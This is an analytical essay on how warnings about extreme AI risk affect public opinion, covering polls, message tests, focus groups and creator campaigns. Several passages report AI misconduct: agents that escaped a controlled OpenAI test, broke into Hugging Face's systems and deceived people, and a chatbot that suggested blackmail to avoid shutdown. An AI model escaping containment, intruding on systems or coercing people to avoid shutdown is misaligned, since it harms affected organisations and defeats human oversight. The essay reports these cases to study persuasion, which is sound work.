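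Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to different AI warnings and then counted signatures, donations or contacts with legislators. The available studies measure only opinions. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, based on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison with a child who inherits a company and must hire adults to run it. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This is some evidence that superintelligence is not too abstract to affect people's views on policy, but supporting regulation in a survey is easier than acting on that support.

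Another experiment, described in the forum post *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, compared frightening, hopeful and mixed articles about existential risk from AI. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, mainly by making readers afraid, and the hopeful one raised it the least. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect. A campaigner who measured only fear or only credibility would therefore misjudge the article.

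Cost may be one reason researchers rarely measure action. If one warning leads 2% of its readers to sign a petition and another leads 3%, a researcher needs about 3,800 readers of each warning for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying that many participants would be expensive, but a campaign group with a large mailing list could run the experiment almost for free.

### Where AI ranks among people's worries

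In some surveys, people rank AI against other problems, such as crime, and in others they rank the dangers of AI against each other. Extinction could come last among those dangers even in a country where people considered AI the biggest political issue.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that AI ranks low among the public's priorities. Their employer, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, thinks this could change because AI affects problems that already rank high. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, the 2025 survey in five countries, found that people expected AI to make almost everything they care about worse. The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) reported even more negative views in Sweden, where people considered war and terrorism, and crime and violence, the biggest problems in society and expected AI to worsen both. A Swede who ranks crime first and AI tenth might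 therefore still want AI regulated because they expect it to worsen crime.

AI may also rank higher now. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years probably favours AI, since people expect it to change quickly. Someone who can't pay this month's rent might answer differently if asked about today. The poll also can't show whether extreme warnings contributed, because people now see much more of AI at work and in the news, which could also explain the ranking.

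When people rate the dangers of AI separately, they express nearly as much concern about extreme risks as about everyday ones. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults for its Pulse project between February and April 2025. Most said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). About half of the sample also rated their agreement with several positions on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger and 1.4 for concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. People who agreed with one of these views also tended to agree with the other.

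A forced choice can turn a small gap like this into a large one. If everyone cared slightly more about privacy than about catastrophe, they would all pick the catastrophe message as the worse of the two, and its MaxDiff score would fall as much as if they didn't care about catastrophe at all.

How low a danger of AI ranks also depends on which other dangers are on the list. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, jobs fourth and superintelligence 13th. But average concern about superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned", the midpoint of the scale. Many items in the middle of the list scored too close together for their order to mean much.

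Relationships with AI came 15th in Clearer Thinking's survey, below superintelligence. But in Seismic's survey, more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend relationships as a campaign theme. The difference may come from the wording. Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions, which many people will never form, while a question about AI disrupting relationships could apply to anyone with a family. Existential risk ranks low more consistently. Seismic also found that the public ranked it lowest among potential concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

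Clearer Thinking also tested whether more detail would make people more concerned. It randomly gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each problem and 203 others the same definition plus a longer description. The longer text on superintelligence described a scenario with a billion AIs, each smarter than the smartest human, and "the end of all life on earth". On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher with the longer texts, but this difference could be due to chance.

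This result is too little to conclude, as Travis M. does, that frightening detail does not meaningfully increase concern. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines raised ratings of existential risk by only 0.25 to 0.28 points on a similar scale, and measuring that increase required thousands of participants. The 0.14 figure is also an average across all 16 problems, so it can't show how people responded to the billion AIs. Both groups had already read that superintelligence "drastically surpasses human cognitive abilities", so the experiment didn't test the effect of mentioning superhuman ability.

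### Majorities for limits on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

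| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only after confirming it is safe and controllable | 57% | 64% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Competing with other countries is a good reason to develop it | 60% | 59% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to develop it | 63% | 65% |

Respondents were slightly more cautious about the more powerful AI and no more enthusiastic about it. This counts somewhat against the view that talk of superhuman ability advertises the technology, at least among the general public. The results also don't suggest that people dismissed the idea, since 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the description of superhuman AI mentioned "extreme risks" while the other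 mentioned "significant risks". Every respondent also answered about both systems, so some may have felt they should be more cautious about the stronger one.

People who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious about superhuman AI. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about current abilities, 72% wanted it never developed or developed only once it is safe, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. Knowing about AI evidently doesn't lead most people to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

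Later polls found similar majorities. The Future of Life Institute (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 to choose between pairs of opposing statements. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% preferred a conditional ban on superintelligence, and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The two policies were only four points apart, although children and existential risk had ranked near opposite ends of the October message test.

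People can support a policy and still give it a low priority. Suppose a voter rates the importance of rent at 10, health care at 9, crime at 8 and AI at 7. She supports a ban on superhuman AI when a pollster asks, but doesn't list AI among her top three problems. If every voter were like her, the ban would have 100% support and nobody would list AI in their top three. She would vote for a candidate with a better housing plan even if he opposed the ban.

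Question wording also affects how much support a survey finds. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% wanted superhuman AI never developed, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. A campaigner could honestly quote any of these figures. "Until safety is proven" makes a pause easy to support, because opposing it sounds like favouring unsafe AI. It also leaves open who decides what counts as proof, so one respondent may imagine a six-month delay and another a permanent ban.

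Some poll questions include an argument for only one side. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned medical research or competition with China.

Wording probably doesn't account for all of the majority support for limits on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,330 American adults how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% said too little, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. This suggests that people don't need to hear about superhuman AI to want more regulation, though wanting more regulation doesn't necessarily mean supporting a ban on superintelligence.

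### Whether rules against everyday harms would prevent catastrophes

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about jobs and children can win laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, an effect they call spillover. For example, suicides linked to chatbots could lead lawmakers to pass the four kinds of law in the table. How much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on its details.

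| Law | How it could help prevent a catastrophe | Where it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Testers could also look for dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons | A test of how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager won't detect them, and an AI could do harm before its release |
| Independent audits | Auditors would gain experience and access to the companies | They may check only what the law lists |
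| Liability for harm | Companies would take more care to avoid accidents | No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and nobody could sue after extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff could report any kind of danger | Somebody has to notice the danger first |

Spillover is more plausible for children than for jobs, although jobs came first in the message test. People who fear unemployment may ask for retraining or money, neither of which makes a dangerous AI safer. A poll by The Argument, a magazine, found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. A campaign about jobs could therefore get its supporters everything they asked for without reducing the risk of extinction. It would do more to reduce that risk if it persuaded them that companies should develop AI more slowly.

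Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They offer this as an analogy, not a prediction. The Clean Air Act of 1970 shows how action on one worry can extend to another. Congress passed it largely because of smog, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered greenhouse gases. A similar 37-year delay would be too long for anyone who expects superhuman AI within a decade.

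Campaigners can also make the connection themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues think spillover depends on this. Some evidence suggests that audiences will accept it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a message that began with current problems, including jobs and harm to children, and ended with future catastrophes appealed to conservative and liberal men and women. But their reactions don't show what lawmakers would do. Lawmakers might stop at an age limit, or the industry might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

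The Future of Life Institute is trying something similar in practice. Its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) announces spending of six or seven figures in each of several states to support laws that protect residents' safety, privacy, jobs and health care. The institute calls the campaign a "springboard" for further safety measures. Its success will depend on what those states do after passing the popular laws.

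## How real incidents, message order and messengers affect belief in extreme AI risks

Hearing that the heads of AI companies were warning of catastrophe did not convince conservative focus groups in the United States in late July 2026. In August, conservatives instead heard about a real incident and found catastrophe much more plausible. Engagious, the firm that ran the groups, concludes that people need an example of actual harm before they will believe in extreme risks. That may be right, but the firm changed several parts of its script at once, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

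### Two rounds of dial tests

In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Researchers plot each group's average rating moment by moment, so they can see which sentences raised or lowered ratings among, for example, conservative men or liberal women. Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* describes using the method on a test advertisement about American manufacturing to find out what united and divided Trump's supporters and other voters. The ratings capture immediate reactions, and a listener may rate a sentence low only because the previous one annoyed her.

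Engagious tested its scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

| | Round 1 (28 and 29 July) | Round 2 (13 and 20 August) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Claim about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
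| Reaction to the case for catastrophic risk | Fairly convincing to liberals, unconvincing to conservatives | Much more plausible |

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

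Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but publishes no scores. It also doesn't name a client or give the number of participants, so we can't tell whether the people who paid for the research wanted a particular answer, or whether the findings about conservatives come from 15 people or 60.

There was no control group either. The second script may have done better because it described a real event, because it dropped three executives whom conservatives distrusted, or because it admitted that the danger sounds like a film. Separating these explanations would take four scripts, two featuring the executives and two the incident, with one of each pair admitting that the danger sounds like a film. A fifth script with neither the executives nor the incident would show whether the executives had done any harm.

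### How much one incident shows

A listener who doubts that AI could kill everyone may have three separate doubts. She may doubt that AI would ever escape its makers' control, that an escaped AI would be powerful enough to kill everyone, or that it would go on to do so. Her estimate of the danger is the product of the three chances. Suppose she puts them at 10%, 20% and 50%:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%

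If the Hugging Face story raises the first figure to 80%, her estimate rises to 8%, although she has learned nothing about whether AI could kill anyone. But she could also find it reassuring that the companies found the agents before anyone died. If she halves the second figure for that reason, her estimate will be 4%.

The story in Engagious's outline does not depend on a grand description of AI. A model escapes, hacks other computers and deceives people, all of which human criminals also do. The script presumably became more believable because the AI had done something its makers didn't want, not because it sounded more powerful. This fits the prediction in the forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* that events would change minds.

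A real event isn't always necessary, since Ward's most compelling story was the hypothetical one about a nerve agent. But most people know far less about software that escapes control than about poison, so they may have needed a real example. By autumn far more people had heard of Hugging Face, and telling them about it again may add less.

### Science fiction and miracle cures

Trippenbach and colleagues fear that audiences treat warnings about AI as fiction. Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but found catastrophe more plausible than those in the first round had. Engagious suggests that the script's mention of Hollywood gave participants a familiar reference point.

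A film can also come to mind because someone is already worried. The Associated Press interviewed a truck driver from rural Minnesota for a poll in October 2026. According to a Bulgarian report of the poll, *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо*, he could easily picture driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway and taking his job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said people make the connection immediately, and added that he had no real control over what was happening. He sounds resigned rather than dismissive.

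Acknowledging that a warning about AI sounds like a film might help, because it shows listeners who are already thinking of killer robots that the speaker has thought of them too. The speaker can then explain how the real danger differs. But without a real incident to point to, saying so may just confirm what sceptics were thinking.

Participants were just as sceptical of good news. Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised dramatic improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, and they doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

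Terror management theory might explain why people reject warnings of extinction, but it would not explain why they reject promises of a longer life, which pose no threat to defend against. If people reject both, they more likely doubt very large claims about AI, or the people who make them. The evidence is weak, because participants who had just heard a warning may have been less receptive to promises. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans are optimistic about AI's contribution to science, so they do not dismiss every benefit.

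### Starting with present harms

Engagious recommends the following order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific policies: government testing, compulsory reports of incidents, a "kill switch", stricter export controls on chips, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

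Engagious started its research with the idea that a speaker can earn credibility by talking about what already worries people, then use it to introduce something stranger. The first round is some evidence against relying on this approach alone, because conservatives who heard about present problems still found the catastrophes implausible. Neither round compared two orders of the same material, so the incident might have worked just as well in the opening sentence.

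Campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction. One forum post is titled *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die". They ask to hear more, he says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Their curiosity doesn't show that they agree with him, and they can ask him questions, which a reader can't do. An alarming first sentence can still make people want to keep listening, an advantage that a dial test would miss because its participants have to listen to the whole script anyway.

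Some voters move from worrying about present harms to worrying about extreme ones without a campaigner's prompting. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress describes planning to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters raised it at every event in the first week, mostly to ask about children, scams and schooling. The following summer, a 73-year-old watermelon grower was discussing fertiliser and diesel prices when he asked about "these rogue bots" and said they might kill everyone. The candidate had studied AI at Stanford, which may have attracted more voters with questions about it than usual.

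A campaign may not need the third step. In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. These doubts are about response efficacy, so more proof of the danger wouldn't resolve them. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

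Guardrails Alliance, a political committee allied with the Democrats, concentrates on who controls AI. It ran focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. Its representative told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that after the November elections it advised Democrats in Congress to say that "AI oligarchs" and their political allies are out of step with the public. This message could win votes for regulation, but the resulting laws might deal only with electricity bills and noise.

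### Public opinion after the incident

By mid-September 2026, most Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote.

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
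| Significant | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total | 63% | 61% | 72% |

Conservatives in general evidently did not find the idea absurd, although Engagious's groups had in July. But the poll can't show that the Hugging Face hack persuaded them. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) attributes the new concern to the hack, the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic and alarming estimates published by other insiders, all within a few months. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, also thinks the incident reached people far outside the AI world, but he was reporting from a conference of people who work on AI.

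Repeated poll questions give a better idea of how much opinion changed, and the changes are small. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points, so there may have been no change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. Neither question was about extinction, and belief in that risk could have risen while opinions of everyday AI stayed the same.

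The salience of AI seems to have changed more. The newsletter post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Lawmakers may have reacted faster than voters. Soares planned to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came, asking questions such as how much time was left. He says he previously had to fight for their attention. At least one congressman, Greg Casar, had reportedly taken the danger seriously since reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the book's blunt argument reached him before the incident.

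In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Executives and people who resign

Bender and Hanna think some executives warn about AI to sell it. If the public agreed, an executive's warning might persuade nobody, which could explain why Engagious's conservatives were not persuaded. But those conservatives may have found the danger implausible whoever described it. The script also named three executives together, so we can't tell whether one in particular put people off.

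General distrust of executives doesn't prevent fear of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100). Some of them may fear AI partly because they don't trust the people building it.

People's general trust in a speaker is a poor guide to how they respond to a particular warning. A voter might think an executive greedy and reckless but still believe him when he says his product is dangerous. A limited search found no poll on whether Americans consider executives' warnings about their own products sincere.

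A reader should give more weight to a speaker who has no motive to exaggerate, as the earlier calculation showed, and more still to one who loses something by speaking. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He stressed that his post was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators were not convinced despite his resignation, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

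*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* argues that the marketing theory can't be right, because AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees feel they have to resign before speaking. This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that their employers are, because a company might want its chief executive to give a careful speech about powerful AI without wanting its engineers to tell reporters that everyone will die.

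The executives' warnings may also sound different now than when Engagious tested them in July. In September, Amodei called for slower development, with support from Altman and Musk. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about such calls. An executive who asks for limits on his own business looks more sincere than one who mentions doom while launching a product, though a cynic could reply that regulation would hurt his smaller rivals more.

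Campaigners outside the companies also face questions about their motives. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump call them "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Some of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic, which gives the accusation some basis.

A university scientist with no stake in AI may not be the ideal messenger, because evidence from messages on other topics is mixed. Attributing a view about poetry to T. S. Eliot helped persuade readers who strongly disagreed with it, but people showed about as much reactance to a doctor's advice on sugar as to a child's.

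A direct test would be fairly simple. A researcher could give four groups the same warning but attribute it to a different source in each: the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned, a scientist with no industry funding, or nobody. She would ask separately about the speaker's expertise and honesty, because readers may think an executive knows more about AI than the scientist and still trust him less. She could also have half of the speakers ask for a law that would cost them money.

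### Warnings from online creators

AI safety groups have begun paying people whom audiences already know. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

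The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. The creators could choose everyday subjects; Janet Oganah, whose audience is about 70% women, mostly discusses AI and work.

Creators may also be better at avoiding jargon. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, where a small, mostly male crowd carried signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". Few passers-by would know that a GPU is a computer chip. Ladish says that technical terms mean nothing to most people, and a creator who has just learned them is more likely to notice this.

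Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail he had found in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. This is almost a test of a single word, but the new word made the harm more severe without making the AI more capable. Spartz also didn't show the two titles to random halves of an audience, so YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason.

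These figures measure attention, not whether viewers believed the videos, and sponsorship could make a familiar presenter less convincing. ControlAI paid for an episode with Hank Green, a star of *SciShow*, who says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Viewers who hear his doubts might find the message less convincing, or they might trust him more because he doesn't seem to be promoting a cause. A campaign could measure the effect on belief by surveying viewers of a sponsored episode and viewers of an ordinary one, if it could randomly assign who saw which.

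### A plain definition that calms people

The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to talk about social issues, has tested a description of AI that is nearly the opposite of grandiose. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are.

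In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five such definitions and answered the questions again. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and the two best definitions made people focus less on AI as something conscious. Everyone read a definition, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the change.

FrameWorks Institute then ran three larger experiments with 7,867 American adults. Each experiment included a control group that read nothing. Most of the messages were about bias.

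| Message | Belief | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |

The effects are modest and uncertain. The third experiment divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a control group, about 225 per group, so it could easily have missed a small effect. With so many messages and several outcomes, a few results would also look significant by chance.

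Some people in the focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over". They seemed reassured when they read a definition saying that AI has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as a success, because it wants people to stop worrying about a takeover and think about bias in policing, health care and child welfare. The same definition would hurt the efforts of a campaigner who believes a takeover is possible.

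Plain wording can make AI seem more or less dangerous. Myers and Everett's participants saw AI as more dangerous after reading a plain statement that it would surpass human intelligence, while FrameWorks' definition described a tool that people control. The reassurance also rests on the doubtful assumption that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to be conscious to do it.

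FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners not to lead by describing AI as an unstoppable force and not to attribute intentions to it. Campaigners warning about superintelligence can follow the first by saying that nobody has built it and that governments can prevent it. The second is harder to follow in a story about agents that did what their makers didn't want. A writer can still hold the company responsible, for example by writing "OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and they broke into another company."

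The experiments also asked about support for regulation and whether society could reduce bias in AI, but the published charts cover only what people understood, so we can't tell whether the calmer participants wanted stronger laws or just stopped worrying. FrameWorks finished its research in August 2024, and people who have since heard about Hugging Face may find it harder to believe that AI is only a process that humans control.
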